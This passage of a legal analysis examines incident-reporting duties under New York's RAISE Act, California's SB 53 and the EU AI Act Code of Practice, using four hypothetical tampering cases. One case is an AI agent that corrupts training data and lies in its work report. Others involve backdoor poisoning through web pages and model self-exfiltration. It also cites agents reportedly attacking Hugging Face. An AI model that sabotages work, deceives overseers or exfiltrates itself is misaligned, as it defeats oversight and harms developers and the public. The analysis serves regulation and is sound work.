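The bill passed the Senate on 12 June 2025 by a near-unanimous vote, according to IAPP's *NY sends AI frontier model bill to the governor's desk*. Hochul had until the end of the year to act, and speculation about a veto lasted until 19 December, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026). New York governors sometimes sign a bill in return for the legislature's promise to pass agreed changes, known as chapter amendments. Hochul made such amendments a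 condition of her approval, according to the law firm Davis Polk (2026).

Governor Hochul objected that the bill lacked "adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Her signing memo, reproduced in Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate*, describes the agreement as "certain clarifications". It mentions published safety frameworks, a 72-hour deadline and a new office to receive reports, but not that unauthorised access to weights would no longer be reportable unless someone was hurt.

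In public, Hochul argued for consistency between states. GRC Report's *New York Moves to Rein In Frontier AI* quotes her saying that the law built on California's framework and created "a unified benchmark among the country's leading tech states" while the federal government lagged. A company that trains one model for the whole country does benefit from a single definition.

The findings that open S. 8828, which State Senator Andrew Gounardes introduced on 8 January 2026, give the legislature's case for the new text. According to those findings, developers' voluntary disclosures were not consistent enough to protect the public, and timely incident reports would alert the authorities to "ongoing and emerging risks". These are good reasons for a reporting duty, but they don't explain why it should apply only after an injury when an intruder has already reached the weights.

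Lawmakers kept a deadline much shorter than California's and got rulemaking power for the new office, but they accepted lower maximum fines. These fell from $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones to $1 million and $3 million. Hochul reportedly preferred a flat $1 million, according to Davis Wright Tremaine.

| | Passed June 2025 | Signed 27 March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who must report | Companies that have already trained a frontier model and spent over $100 million on computing for such models | Every frontier developer, including one that has only begun its first run |
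| Events reportable without actual harm | Autonomous behaviour, access to or theft of weights, failed controls, unauthorised use | Deception by a model |
| Evidence of risk | Demonstrable evidence of an increased risk | A manner that demonstrates materially increased risk |
| Scale of the harm at risk | At least 100 dead or seriously injured, or at least $1 billion | More than 50 dead or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion |
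| Source of the harm | Use, storage or release of a model | Development, storage, use or deployment of a model |
| Tests | No exception | Exception for evaluations designed to elicit the deception |
| Reports go to | Attorney General and the Division of Homeland Security and Emergency Services | The new office in the Department of Financial Services |

The amendment widened some parts of the law. It now covers a start-up in its first large training run, and it counts risks that arise while a company is still developing a model. Davis Polk's summary of the final act uses the 2025 wording, which describes the harm as coming from a developer's "use, storage, or release" of a model. A developer with an unfinished model should go by the statute instead, because it includes the word "development".

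For tampering, though, the change clearly narrowed the definition, and this affects how a court would read the current text. Anyone arguing that Case C is reportable without an injury would have to explain why the legislature repealed a definition that listed unauthorised access and required no injury. They could reply that Hochul called the changes "clarifications" in her signing memo, and a clarification shouldn't change what a law covers. But a signing memo can't restore a repealed definition, and the new clause on weights requires death or bodily injury.

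The 2025 act was due to take effect on the ninetieth day after it became law, which was 19 March 2026. Eight days later, Hochul signed the amendment that moved the date to 1 January 2027. On a literal reading, the broad definition was in force for about a week. The state treats 1 January 2027 as the start of the duty, so this is unlikely to matter.

Hochul's benchmark may extend to Illinois, where SB 315 also starts in 2027. Infobae describes SB 315 as a similar law with independent audits added, but that doesn't establish that it uses the same four clauses, so a developer there should check the statute's definition.

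### What could still widen the duty

Section 1429 of the amended act lets the new office, DIGIT, adopt rules to implement the law. The office also "may consider additional reporting or publication requirements" where these would serve safety and transparency. The examples given are requirements covering information after a critical safety incident, plans and protocols for sharing information, and the transmission of safety frameworks to the office.

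DIGIT couldn't delete the words "death or bodily injury" from the definition, since they are in the statute. It could try to create a separate report, for example one that developers must file whenever someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights. That would cover Case C, but it would cover Case A only if the rule also mentioned training code.

A developer challenging such a rule would argue that the legislature had just repealed this duty, that an office can't bring it back, and that none of the listed examples concerns an event outside the four clauses. DIGIT could answer that the list is expressly not exhaustive, and that the lawmakers who narrowed the definition also gave it a power over *additional* reporting, which should have some effect. A rule asking for more detail about incidents that are already reportable looks safe from such a challenge. A rule that covered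 harmless tampering would be open to a serious one, though the office would have a reasonable argument.

Penalties for ignoring such a rule would also be less certain. The Attorney General can seek fines from a large developer that fails to report an incident under section 1422 or to transmit a document required "under this article". Fines for not filing a report required only by a rule would depend on whether the report counts as such a document.

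Davis Polk notes that the department must publish its draft rules for public comment before adopting them, so developers should get some warning. The department has regulated cybersecurity for almost a decade, and Davis Wright Tremaine expects that it may seek a similar leading role on AI. Given its experience with computer intrusions, the department might well see Case C as within its responsibilities.

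The state's steps so far have been mostly administrative. WRFA's *AI Developers Required To Register With NYS, Follow Strict Guidelines* reports that in September 2026 Hochul announced DIGIT's first full-time hire, Marc Gilman, as deputy director for the act. The registration portal followed in November. The National Law Review reports that the department has also issued guidance that large developers should file their summaries of catastrophic risk from internal use within 30 days of the end of each calendar quarter. The Review's guide to the act, recent enough to cover the Attorney General's new enforcement unit, advises companies to assess the facts against the statutory definition and mentions no rule that widens it.

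Federal standards could also change what some developers have to report. DIGIT may designate a federal reporting standard that is equivalent to or stricter than New York's, and a developer may then choose to follow it instead. A developer that does so violates the New York act if it breaks the federal standard. A federal rule that covered break-ins without injury could therefore bind a developer in New York, but only one that had opted in. No such federal standard existed when Davis Polk wrote its summary.

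From 2028, DIGIT must include any updates to the law that it recommends in its annual report, but lawmakers may act sooner. At the end of October 2026, Gounardes and Assemblymember Jordan Wright introduced a bill known as the RAISE Act 2.0, which would give companies 72 hours to report significant increases in a model's risk, according to StateScoop's *New York’s RAISE Act 2.0 would expand AI oversight* (2026). Gounardes, whose amendment had removed the 2025 test of increased risk, said in support of the new bill that "we can't trust Big Tech companies to regulate themselves".

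## The EU definition and the Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act defines a serious incident by harm that has already happened, so the definition alone would leave out almost all tampering that a developer catches in time. But the European Commission also expects providers to report serious cybersecurity breaches, even when they have caused no such harm, and the Code of Practice has a category for them. The developer in Case C has nothing to report in California or New York, but probably has something to report in the EU if the Act covers its unfinished model. It is less clear how firmly the Commission could insist on a report, because neither its guidelines nor the Code can amend the Act.

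### What the Act requires

Article 3(49), which the European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) reproduces, defines a serious incident as "an incident or malfunctioning of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to" at least one of four outcomes.

| Point | Outcome in the Act's words | What a tampered model might do to cause it |
|---|---|---|
| (a) | "the death of a person, or serious harm to a person's health" | Approve a dangerous dose of a medicine |
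| (b) | "a serious and irreversible disruption of the management or operation of critical infrastructure" | Wreck equipment at a power substation that takes years to replace |
| (c) | "the infringement of obligations under Union law intended to protect fundamental rights" | Reject job applicants because of their ethnicity |
| (d) | "serious harm to property or the environment" | Destroy a customer's data |

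Article 55(1)(c) requires providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to track, document and report, "without undue delay", "relevant information about serious incidents and possible corrective measures to address them".

The definition does not specify who or what must cause a serious incident, so it applies to incidents caused by an employee, an intruder or an AI agent. It also does not include the word "unauthorised", so an honest mistake can qualify, just as sabotage can.

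For harm outside the company, the EU definition is mostly wider than the clauses in California and New York. If an altered model destroyed $900 million of hospital records and hurt nobody, neither state's clause on weights would apply. In the EU, the loss would be serious harm to property. It might also count as an irreversible disruption of infrastructure, because the Commission's draft mentions patient data that nobody can reliably restore. The EU definition is narrower for injuries, which have to be serious, while the states count any bodily injury. Under the draft, serious injuries can include those that put someone in hospital and temporary impairments of a body function.

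### A definition for systems, a duty for model providers

The Act defines an AI system (European Commission, *Article 3*) roughly as a machine-based system that works with some autonomy and infers from its input how to produce outputs. A general-purpose model is one component of such a system. For example, a chatbot is a system made by connecting a model's weights to software that takes in questions and returns answers. Article 3(49) defines incidents in systems, but Article 55 puts the reporting duty on companies that provide models.

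A literal reading of the definition excludes Cases A and C, because a half-trained model stored on the developer's cluster isn't yet part of any system. Case B is a little less clear, because the auditor must have run the model in some kind of test software. The agent in Case D is a system on any ordinary reading, because it takes instructions, operates software and edits files.

A developer could adopt this literal reading without implying that Article 55(1)(c) is pointless, because a model's provider would still have to report if a chatbot built on the model led to someone's death.

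The Commission reads the term differently. Its draft guidance acknowledges that Article 3(49) defines the term only for AI systems, and it refers model providers to the Code and to the Commission's guidelines of July 2025. According to those guidelines, the AI Office treats any incident or malfunctioning of a general-purpose model as serious if it leads to one of the four outcomes. This adaptation is sensible because a flaw in a model can affect every product built on it. It also means that a problem during training can be an incident, so the result in the four cases depends mainly on what the incident led to.

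### Whether a corrupted model is an incident

The Act doesn't define "incident". The European Commission tried to explain the word in its draft guidance on Article 73, which sets a separate reporting duty for providers of high-risk systems, such as some that screen job applicants. The Commission published the draft for comment in September 2025 and stated that it doesn't cover reports under Article 55. A model developer can therefore use the draft only by analogy, although it interprets the same words.

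In the draft, an incident is an unplanned deviation in performance, and a malfunction is a failure to perform as intended. Examples include a significant drop in accuracy and unexpected behaviour. The corrupted model in Case A and the backdoored model in Case B would meet that description. In Case C the altered checkpoint never ran, so there was no deviation in performance.

Case C would have a different status under other definitions that the Commission mentions. The NIS2 Directive, the EU's general cybersecurity law, defines an incident as an event that compromises, among other things, the integrity of stored data. An altered checkpoint fits that definition, but the Commission notes that definitions from other laws do not apply to the AI Act. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation whose framework the Commission wants to follow where possible, uses "AI incident" for an event that causes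 actual harm and "AI hazard" for one that could. Under the OECD's terms, Case C would be a hazard.

### What the incident has to lead to

Under the draft's main test of causation, an incident causes a harm if the harm, in its concrete form, would not have happened without the incident. Indirect causes also count. If a system misreads a medical scan and a doctor relies on the result, the system has led to the patient's injury even though the doctor chose the treatment.

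This makes harm from a released backdoor much easier to classify than in California or New York. Suppose the auditor in Case B had missed the backdoor, and the model later wrote faulty software for a hospital that put a patient in intensive care. In California, the duty to report would depend on how a court read the clauses on weights and loss of control. In the EU, the developer would mainly have to ask whether the patient would have been injured anyway.

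The draft limits causation to cases in which people use a system for its intended purpose or misuse it in a foreseeable way. A developer would have a weak argument that using a stranger's secret trigger phrase is neither, because researchers have published experiments on planting such triggers through ordinary-looking training data.

None of the four cases has caused external harm, so the only listed outcome any of them might have reached is serious harm to property.

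### Whether a ruined run is serious harm to property

Under the draft, damage to property is serious if the owner can no longer use the property for its intended purpose. The cost of repair should exceed 5% of the purchase price, but cost alone doesn't determine whether the damage is serious. The Commission would also consider whether the owner can restore the property and whether the damage affects related operations.

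Nobody bought the half-trained model in Case A, so the nearest equivalent to a purchase price is the developer's $600 million budget. Five per cent of that is $30 million, or four and a half days of computing, while the $133 million loss is about 22 per cent. The corrupted weights are useless for their purpose, and the loss delays whatever the developer planned to build on the model. The clean checkpoint from day 20 makes the loss slightly less serious, because the developer can restore what it lost, at a cost, but overall the loss is still serious by the draft's standard. Article 3(49) also does not limit point (d) to other people's property.

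Even so, a ruined run probably isn't a serious incident. The incident has to *lead to* the harm, but in Case A the malfunction and the property damage are the same thing, a model with the wrong weights. A developer who wanted to report could treat the corruption as the incident and the wasted computing as the harm, but money already spent on computing is hard to call damaged property.

Counting a developer's own losses would also have odd consequences. Because the definition covers accidental failures, an ordinary bug that spoiled five days of the run would cost more than $30 million, and the developer would have to report it to the AI Office. Bugs and hardware faults are normal in training at this scale, and the Commission has no obvious use for a report on each one.

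A third objection comes from the purpose of the rules. Article 55 concerns systemic risk, which the Act defines by a model's impact on the Union market due to its reach or its effects on matters such as public health, security and fundamental rights. In Case A, the loss falls on the company that would make the report.

Case D avoids the first of these objections. If the developer had trained the successor on the corrupted data for 20 days before the engineer noticed, the agent's malfunction would have damaged something other than the agent, and the causal chain would be complete. The objections about bugs and purpose would still apply, but they would be weaker if a customer had commissioned the run and owned the weights, because the loss would then fall on someone outside the company.

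### Commitment 9, measure by measure

Commitment 9 of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues) gives more detail on the duty to report serious incidents. It applies along "the entire model lifecycle" and contains four measures.

Measure 9.1 covers how signatories find out about incidents. They consider methods such as user feedback, anonymous reporting channels, bug bounties and monitoring public forums, and they review police reports, news stories, research papers and incident databases. They also tell users and companies that build on their models how to report an incident. These methods suit a model that the public is already using. An anonymous reporting channel would be the most useful of them to the colleague who finds the altered code in Case A.

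Measure 9.2 lists nine kinds of information that a signatory tracks and reports. In Case C, the developer could easily supply some, including the dates, the chain of events, the model involved and its own response. Others are harder to apply. The report should describe "the resulting harm and the victim or affected group", so the developer would have to name itself. It should also include a root cause analysis that describes the model's outputs, but the altered checkpoint never produced any.

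This is not strong evidence that the drafters had in mind only incidents in which a model does something, though a signatory might read it that way. Stolen weights produce no outputs at the developer either, and the next measure expressly mentions the theft of weights. Signatories also supply the information only "to the best of their knowledge", so they can still report an incident when an item doesn't apply.

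Measure 9.3 sorts incidents by outcome and gives each group a reporting deadline, from two days to 15. Three of the four groups cover the outcomes in Article 3(49), divided by urgency. The other group, which has no equivalent in the Act, covers "a serious cybersecurity breach, including the (self-)exfiltration of model weights and cyberattacks". *Self-exfiltration* means that a model copies its own weights out of secure storage.

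For every group, a signatory must also report if it suspects "with reasonable likelihood" that its model led to the outcome. This lowers the standard of proof only for the cause. If someone died after using software written by the backdoored model in Case B, the developer could not wait to report until it had proved the connection. If nobody has been harmed, there is no outcome that the model could be suspected of causing.

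Measure 9.4 requires signatories to keep records for five years. Commitment 9 contains no exemption for small companies, although the Code suggests that they might be exempt from some reporting commitments.

### Whether a breach has to cause harm

The category for breaches seems at first to conflict with the Code's glossary, which gives the Act's definitions priority over any competing interpretation. Since Article 3(49) does not mention breaches, a signatory could argue that Measure 9.3 only sets an earlier deadline for some incidents that already qualify under the Act. On that reading, a break-in that destroyed a customer's property would have to be reported within five days instead of 15, but a break-in that caused no such harm would not be a serious incident.

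The structure of the measure counts against this reading. The measure lists breaches alongside deaths and disrupted infrastructure as something the model's involvement has led to, and it doesn't require any further outcome. The Code's recitals also call for an interpretation in line with the AI Office's guidance, which addresses the point. In its July 2025 guidelines, the European Commission wrote that the reporting duty covers "serious cybersecurity breaches related to the model or its physical infrastructure". It then introduced the four harmful outcomes with "Apart from this", which makes breaches a separate category.

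| | Article 3(49) | Commission guidelines | Code, Measure 9.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incident in | An AI system | A general-purpose model | The signatory's model |
| Reportable outcomes | Four kinds of harm | The same four, or a serious breach | The same four, or a serious breach |
| Link between breach and model | Breaches not listed | Breach "related to" the model or its physical infrastructure | The model's involvement led to the breach |
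| Legal force | Binds every provider | Not binding, but the basis for enforcement | Voluntary |

The guidelines and the Code also describe the link between breach and model differently. The guidelines clearly cover a model that is the *target* of an attack. The Code covers breaches that the model's involvement led to, "directly or indirectly". A model can be involved in a breach by being its target, because the Code's example of exfiltration includes theft by an outsider, in which the model is only stolen. This counters the argument that in Case C the stolen credentials led to the breach and the model played no part.

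### What "serious" adds

Neither the Code nor the guidelines define a serious breach. In the Code's glossary, "including" introduces the minimum that a term covers, so the exfiltration of weights should always count as a serious breach. But not all "cyberattacks" can count, because a large developer would then have to report every phishing email to the AI Office.

The AI Office covers breaches because they may affect two other duties in Article 55, to assess and reduce systemic risks and to protect the model against attack. That reason suggests a better test, under which a breach is serious if it gives the provider good reason to reassess the model's risks, or if it reveals that the provider's security is inadequate in a way that matters for a dangerous model. The breach doesn't have to have done any damage. The NIS2 Directive similarly treats an incident as significant if it has caused severe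 disruption to a service or "is capable of causing" it.

### The intruder in Case C

The Code counts unauthorised access to weights as exfiltration, so the developer in Case C probably can't avoid that classification by showing that nobody copied the file. The integrity check limited the damage, but the stolen credentials might have given the intruder access to the next checkpoint, and the developer may not know what else the intruder read.

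The developer could more plausibly call the breach minor if the checkpoint came from early in the run and the model was still weaker than models that anyone can download. A stolen copy would then give criminals nothing they don't already have, and the Code's security commitment does not apply to models that weak. If the checkpoint came from later in the run, the developer should report the break-in.

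### The agent in Case D

The agent in Case D fits the Code's wording on causation better than the intruder does, because the developer's own model did the tampering. This kind of tampering is a security failure under the Code even if the agent used only the access it already had. The Code allows for an AI model to be an insider threat, and the security measures that Samwald and colleagues list expressly mention "sabotage carried out by models".

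Seriousness is also easier to establish than in Case A. The Code lists loss of control among the systemic risks that every signatory has to consider, with deception as one possible source. An agent that corrupted data and lied about it is evidence of that risk, even if the data itself was harmless. The EU has no equivalent of the deception clause in California and New York, so Case D has to qualify as a breach to be reportable without harm. It probably does if the evidence shows sabotage rather than a careless agent overstating its work.

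Under the Code, it also matters less whether the developer rented the agent from another company. If it did, probably neither company would have to report in California or New York. Under the Code, the company that supplied the agent's model would have to report a serious breach that its model caused at a customer, if it found out. The reporting channels in Measure 9.1 can help it find out.

The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face is the clearest public example of a breach that a model's involvement led to. OpenAI, whose agents carried out the attack, has signed the Code. Under the Code, an incident can be reportable without deaths, $1 billion in damage or deception of the developer, and Commitment 9 has no exception for evaluations. The main remaining question would be whether the Act covered the models involved, some of which may not have been on the EU market.

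### The employee in Case A

The employee in Case A had permission to edit the training code, so "breach" is a less natural word for what happened. Commitment 6, on security, mentions risks from unauthorised releases, unauthorised access and model theft, and the employee did none of these. The developer could also point out that the Code's two examples, exfiltration and cyberattacks, both suggest someone taking or attacking something without authorised access.

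On the other hand, the employee is an insider threat under the Code, and one of the Code's security objectives is to reduce the risk of "sabotage to model training and use". NIS2's definition of an incident, if applied by analogy, would cover an employee who compromises the integrity of data as well as a hacker who does so. The guidelines' phrase "related to the model or its physical infrastructure" is also broad enough to cover a change to the code that sets the weights.

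The $133 million loss does little to make the breach serious, because the AI Office isn't concerned with that kind of harm. The 20 days matter more. As under New York's 2025 text, the developer has to consider what else the same weakness would have let an insider do. A breach is probably reportable if it exposed a way to plant a backdoor, but probably not if it was misuse of a script that only schedules jobs.

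Treating Case A as a breach also avoids the problem with the property argument. A bug that ruins the same 20 days costs the same amount, but it isn't a breach, so the developer doesn't have to report it to the AI Office.

### The poisoned pages in Case B

Publishing a web page, as the outsider did in Case B, is not a break-in. The Code mentions poisoning by name only in its measures on assessing risk, which include reviewing training data for signs of poisoning as one way to gather information. It also expects signatories to check training data for tampering, but lists that check among the defences against insiders.

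The Act itself gives better support for a report. Recital 76, on the security of high-risk systems, lists data poisoning as an example of a cyberattack that exploits training data. If poisoning a high-risk system is a cyberattack, poisoning a general-purpose model presumably is too. The attack in Case B also succeeded in getting the backdoor into the finished model.

It is still debatable whether a successful attack without any intrusion is a *breach*. The developer's protection failed when its filter let the pages through, but no filter can be expected to catch a few hundred pages among billions. The answer should depend on what the backdoor does. If a trigger phrase removes the model's safeguards against helping with weapons, the developer has to reassess the model's risks, and the AI Office would want to know that someone is attempting this. If the phrase produces gibberish, the developer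 can reasonably decide not to report. For backdoors between these extremes, Case B is the most doubtful of the four cases.

### Near misses and earlier drafts

If a case does not qualify as a breach, it is at most a near miss. Under the Code, signatories consider near misses when identifying systemic risks, and a near miss can be a reason to reassess a company's safety framework or update its report on a model. But Measure 9.3 has no category for near misses, so they do not require an incident report of their own.

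The drafters used the term "near miss" elsewhere but left it out of Measure 9.3, so they evidently didn't mean ordinary close calls to be reportable. They did include breaches, though, and the break-in in Case C was a breach regardless of what the integrity check prevented afterwards, so a developer can't dismiss it as a near miss.

The drafting history helps less here than in California. The *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) had 16 commitments for providers of models with systemic risk, compared with ten in the final chapter. Its drafters had also left out performance indicators and "sharpened the reporting Commitments" instead. The text was reorganised so much between versions that a missing phrase is weak evidence that the drafters changed their minds about a particular event. They were also independent experts, not legislators, so their intentions would carry less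 weight in court.

### Who has signed, and what signing does

In September 2026, the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* page listed 21 companies that had signed the Code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. Another company, xAI, had signed only the Safety and Security chapter, and Meta was still not on the list. The safety chapter probably doesn't apply to many of the smaller signatories, because it is relevant only to the few companies whose models have systemic risk.

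The Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, have confirmed that the Code is an adequate way to demonstrate compliance. For signatories, the Commission focuses its enforcement on whether they follow the Code, and it may reduce a fine in light of their commitments. A company that opts out of a chapter loses these advantages for the duties in that chapter. Samwald and colleagues acknowledge in the Code's objectives that following it isn't conclusive proof of compliance.

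The Code influences companies that haven't signed it. The Commission expects them to explain how they comply with Article 55(1)(c), for example by comparing their own measures with the Code's, and warns that they may receive more requests for information and for access to their models. The Commission's reporting template, which it published on 4 November 2025, has fields that follow Commitment 9, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models*. The template is meant for showing compliance with Article 55(1)(c), which binds companies whether or not they have signed the Code.

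*Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, by the law firm act legal, describes Commitment 9 as "a set of binding obligations", though it adds that the Code is voluntary. "Binding" is too strong, because any fine would have to be based on the Act itself, although a signatory that breaks the commitment loses the easiest way to prove that it complies with the Act.

The signatories have also set up a taskforce, which the AI Office chairs, to apply the Code consistently. It would be a natural place to agree on what makes a breach serious, preferably with examples such as these four cases.

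### Whether the Code can widen the Act

The Code is voluntary and cannot add an outcome to the definition in Article 3(49), even if the Commission gives it general validity across the Union through an implementing act. For a company that hasn't signed the Code, the duty to report a breach that caused no harm therefore depends on whether the AI Office has interpreted Article 55(1)(c) correctly.

There are good reasons to doubt that a breach is a "serious incident". The definitions in Article 3 apply "for the purposes of this Regulation", and Article 3(49) is a closed list of four outcomes. The definition can be adapted from systems to models by changing one word, but including breaches would mean adding a fifth outcome. The AI Office explains that breaches may affect the duties in points (b) and (d), which is a good reason to want reports of them but doesn't explain why they meet the definition.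 If the legislature had wanted reports of breaches, it could have required them in point (d), on cybersecurity.

The AI Office can argue that, because the Act doesn't define a serious incident for models, it has to work out a definition from the purpose of Article 55. A provider can hardly manage systemic risk if its most dangerous model has been stolen and the authorities don't know. Recital 115 gives this reading some support because it covers both serious incidents and the protection of weights. But the recital also describes a serious incident as something that the development or use of a model *causes*, and an intruder's break-in fits that description poorly.

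In Case C, the text alone slightly favors a company that has not signed the Code. The company's argument would be much weaker in Case D, where its own model caused the breach and the agent is a system under the literal definition. It could still object that none of the four harms had resulted.

A signatory has little reason to contest the duty to report. It has promised to report serious breaches, the Commission will check whether it does, and the Code's recitals state that reporting an incident "is not an admission of wrongdoing". A signatory in Case C or D should report, and one in Case A should do so if the employee exposed a weakness that a more dangerous insider could use. A company that has not signed the Code can contest the duty, but if it loses, the Commission can fine it up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

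## Duties that apply when no incident report is due

A developer with no incident to report may still have other duties under the same laws. California and New York require the largest developers to follow the security practices they publish, and both regulate what companies say about a model's risks. California also protects some employees who go to the authorities. The EU requires providers of the most capable models to secure them, whether or not an attack occurs. A developer can breach any of these duties even if nobody outside the company is harmed.

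| State duty | Who owes it | When |
|---|---|---|
| Follow the published safety framework | Large frontier developers | At all times |
| Publish and justify a material change to the framework | Large frontier developers | Within 30 days |
| Send the state summaries of risk from internal use | Large frontier developers | Normally every three months |
| Publish a transparency report | All frontier developers, with more detail from large ones | Before or at release |
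| Make no materially misleading statement about catastrophic risk | All frontier developers | At all times |
| Not retaliate against protected employees | All frontier developers, under SB 53 | At all times |

### Keeping the promises in a framework

AGORA's copy of SB 53 requires a large frontier developer to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The framework must cover ten subjects, including the response to critical safety incidents, the security of unreleased weights, and the risk of models getting around oversight. The Attorney General can seek a penalty if the developer doesn't follow its framework.

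The act sets no minimum level of security. A developer describes its own practices and must then follow them, so whether tampering reveals a breach depends on what the developer promised. The invented promises below show how much the wording matters.

| Promise | Case | When the developer has broken it |
|---|---|---|
| A second engineer approves every change to the training code | A | The system let one person make the change alone |
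| Staff screen collected text for signs of poisoning | B | Nobody ran the screening |
| Every account that can reach the weights needs a second proof of identity | C | A stolen password was enough to get in |
| A person checks the data that AI agents prepare | D | Staff relied on the agent's own report |
| The company takes reasonable steps to protect its models | All four | Its precautions were plainly poor |

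In Case A, the developer could argue that it kept the first promise and that a dishonest employee got around the approval rule. This defence is good if the employee forged a colleague's approval, but poor if the rule existed only in a handbook and the software never enforced it, because the act requires the developer to implement its framework as well as write it. In Case B, the developer would not break the second promise if its screening ran but missed the poisoned pages.

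A developer could also publish a framework that covers everything on the statutory list without mentioning training code or data, because the list's security item concerns weights. The employee in Case A would then expose a breach only if corrupting the code counts as modifying the weights, or if the developer had promised more than the act required.

The penalty gives developers a reason to be vague, because a specific promise is easier to break than a vague one. New York's text leaves them less room to do so: the version published by the New York State Senate requires a framework that describes "in detail" how the developer "handles" each subject, whereas California requires only a description of how it "approaches" them.

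It isn't always clear whose promises are enforceable. The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* counted two publicly known frontier developers on 26 January 2026, OpenAI and xAI, and only OpenAI was a large one. That list has probably grown, but outsiders can't easily check it, because developers' transparency reports don't have to state how many operations a model's training used.

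If the developer in Case A adds a code-review rule to its framework on day 60, and the change is material, it must publish the new version and a justification by day 90. It may redact details to protect its cybersecurity, but it must describe what kind of information it withheld and why, and keep the full text for five years. If it tightens its practices without changing the framework, it doesn't have to publish anything.

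### Summaries of risk from internal use

Large developers send each state quarterly summaries of "any assessment of catastrophic risk resulting from internal use" of their frontier models. In California, a developer can switch to another reasonable schedule by notifying the Office of Emergency Services in writing. In New York, the office that receives the summaries must agree to the new schedule.

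These summaries probably don't cover Cases A and C. The definition of catastrophic risk lists "development, storage, use, or deployment" separately, which suggests that training a model or storing a checkpoint doesn't count as using it. The summaries don't cover Case B either, unless staff had used the backdoored model before the audit.

Case D is different because the agent was doing real work inside the company. Even if the developer concludes that the agent's deception didn't increase catastrophic risk enough to require an incident report, it still has to follow the part of its framework on models that circumvent oversight. The agent's forged work report is an obvious reason for a new assessment, which the next summary would then have to cover.

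The summary is a slow way for a state to find out about the episode. If the engineer caught the agent on 5 January 2027, New York's guidance would make the summary due by 30 April, 115 days later, compared with 72 hours for an incident report. The summary might also describe a general risk from agents without mentioning what this one did. The duty covers only existing assessments, so a developer that never assessed the episode would have nothing to summarise, though it might have breached its framework.

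### The transparency report at release

Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report before or when it releases a new or substantially modified frontier model. The basic contents, such as the release date, supported languages and intended uses, don't cover how securely the developer trained the model. Large developers must also summarize their catastrophic-risk assessments, the results, the involvement of outside evaluators and any other steps they took under their framework. They may put all this in a system card, the document that many developers already publish with a new model.

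In Case A, the developer releases a model that it trained from the clean checkpoint. The corrupted model no longer exists, and nothing on the list requires the report to mention it. The report would also appear at least 70 days after the discovery, because the run ends on day 110 even if the developer restarted at once. In Case C, the report would normally leave out the altered checkpoint too, because the list doesn't require it.

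The audit matters more in Case B. If it was part of the developer's assessment of catastrophic risk, the report has to summarise the result, and a summary that omits a dangerous backdoor would be inadequate. The developer could argue that the assessment concerns the model it is releasing, which no longer has the backdoor. That argument is reasonable if the developer retrained the model without the poisoned pages and reassessed it. It is much weaker if the developer only trained the model to ignore one trigger phrase, because the audit is then also evidence about the released model. If the phrase only produced gibberish, the audit has little bearing on catastrophic risk and the report could omit it.

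### What a system card may say about a tampered run

California and New York both ban any "materially false or misleading statement" by a frontier developer about how much catastrophic risk its models pose or how it manages that risk. For large developers, the ban also covers statements about whether they follow their framework. Statements made in good faith and reasonable in the circumstances are exempt.

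Security claims probably count as statements about managing catastrophic risk, because both acts define a framework as a set of protocols for managing that risk and require the framework to cover the security of model weights. Claims about cost or speed would not count, so if the developer in Case A told investors that the run was on schedule, it might break other laws but not the rule on such statements.

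The ban applies to statements, so silence about the sabotage is probably lawful. The developer still risks breaching the ban with a sentence that is literally true but misleading. In Case A, a card could accurately state that no unauthorised change affected the released model, since the developer had returned to the clean checkpoint. It could not safely claim that the company's controls prevent unauthorised changes to training code, because one had remained in place for 20 days.

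In Case B, "our auditors found no backdoors" would be misleading if the auditors had found one that the developer then removed. The developer could more safely write in the card that an audit found a backdoor, that it retrained the model without the pages responsible, and that a second search found nothing. It should still not claim that the model has no backdoors, because searches miss them.

In Case C, an intruder reached the checkpoint, so the developer can't claim that nobody outside the company has accessed its weights. It can write that it found no evidence of copying if it kept logs that would show copying. Without such logs, that statement would be true but misleading, because the developer couldn't have found any evidence.

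In Case D, an engineer noticed by chance that the data didn't match the agent's report, so a card that credits the company's monitoring with catching deceptive agents would be inaccurate. The same applies to the internal-use summary, which is also a statement even though the public never sees it.

Suppose the developer had published a page on day 30 describing its training controls as effective, in good faith and ten days before it learned of the sabotage. Neither statute explains whether leaving the page online after day 40 counts as making the statement again. Repeating the claim in the next system card clearly does, so the developer should correct the page before copying its text.

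### Employees who go to the authorities

SB 53 added whistleblower rules to California's Labor Code. They protect a "covered employee", defined as one "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". This employee may report a violation of SB 53, or a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk. The employee needs only reasonable cause to believe that the information shows one of these, so the rules also protect someone who makes an honest and reasonable mistake.

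The Institute for Law & AI says it is an open question who counts as a "covered employee", and that courts may have to decide. It notes that security staff could qualify, because the whistleblower rules' wider definition of an incident includes property loss. On that reading, the person who investigates the altered checkpoint in Case C is covered. The colleague in Case A who finds the corrupted code may be an ordinary training engineer, and probably isn't covered.

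The colleague still has some protection. California's general whistleblower statute, section 1102.5, covers any employee who reports a suspected violation of any law, including SB 53. The colleague could therefore report that the company ignored its own framework, published a misleading system card or failed to file a required incident report. Reporting the sabotage itself is riskier. If the developer kept its promises and didn't have to file a report, it has broken no rule in SB 53, and $133 million of wasted computing isn't a danger to public health. The colleague would have to rely on a reasonable belief that a report was due, which the disputes over the definition make easier to defend.

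The rules also protect a covered employee only if the information goes to the Attorney General, a federal authority, a superior, or a covered colleague with power to investigate. That list omits the Office of Emergency Services, which receives the incident reports. An employee who reports a violation to that office can rely on section 1102.5, which protects disclosures to any government agency. But an employee who tells the office about a danger that involves no violation may have no protection under either provision, even though its portal accepts reports from the public.

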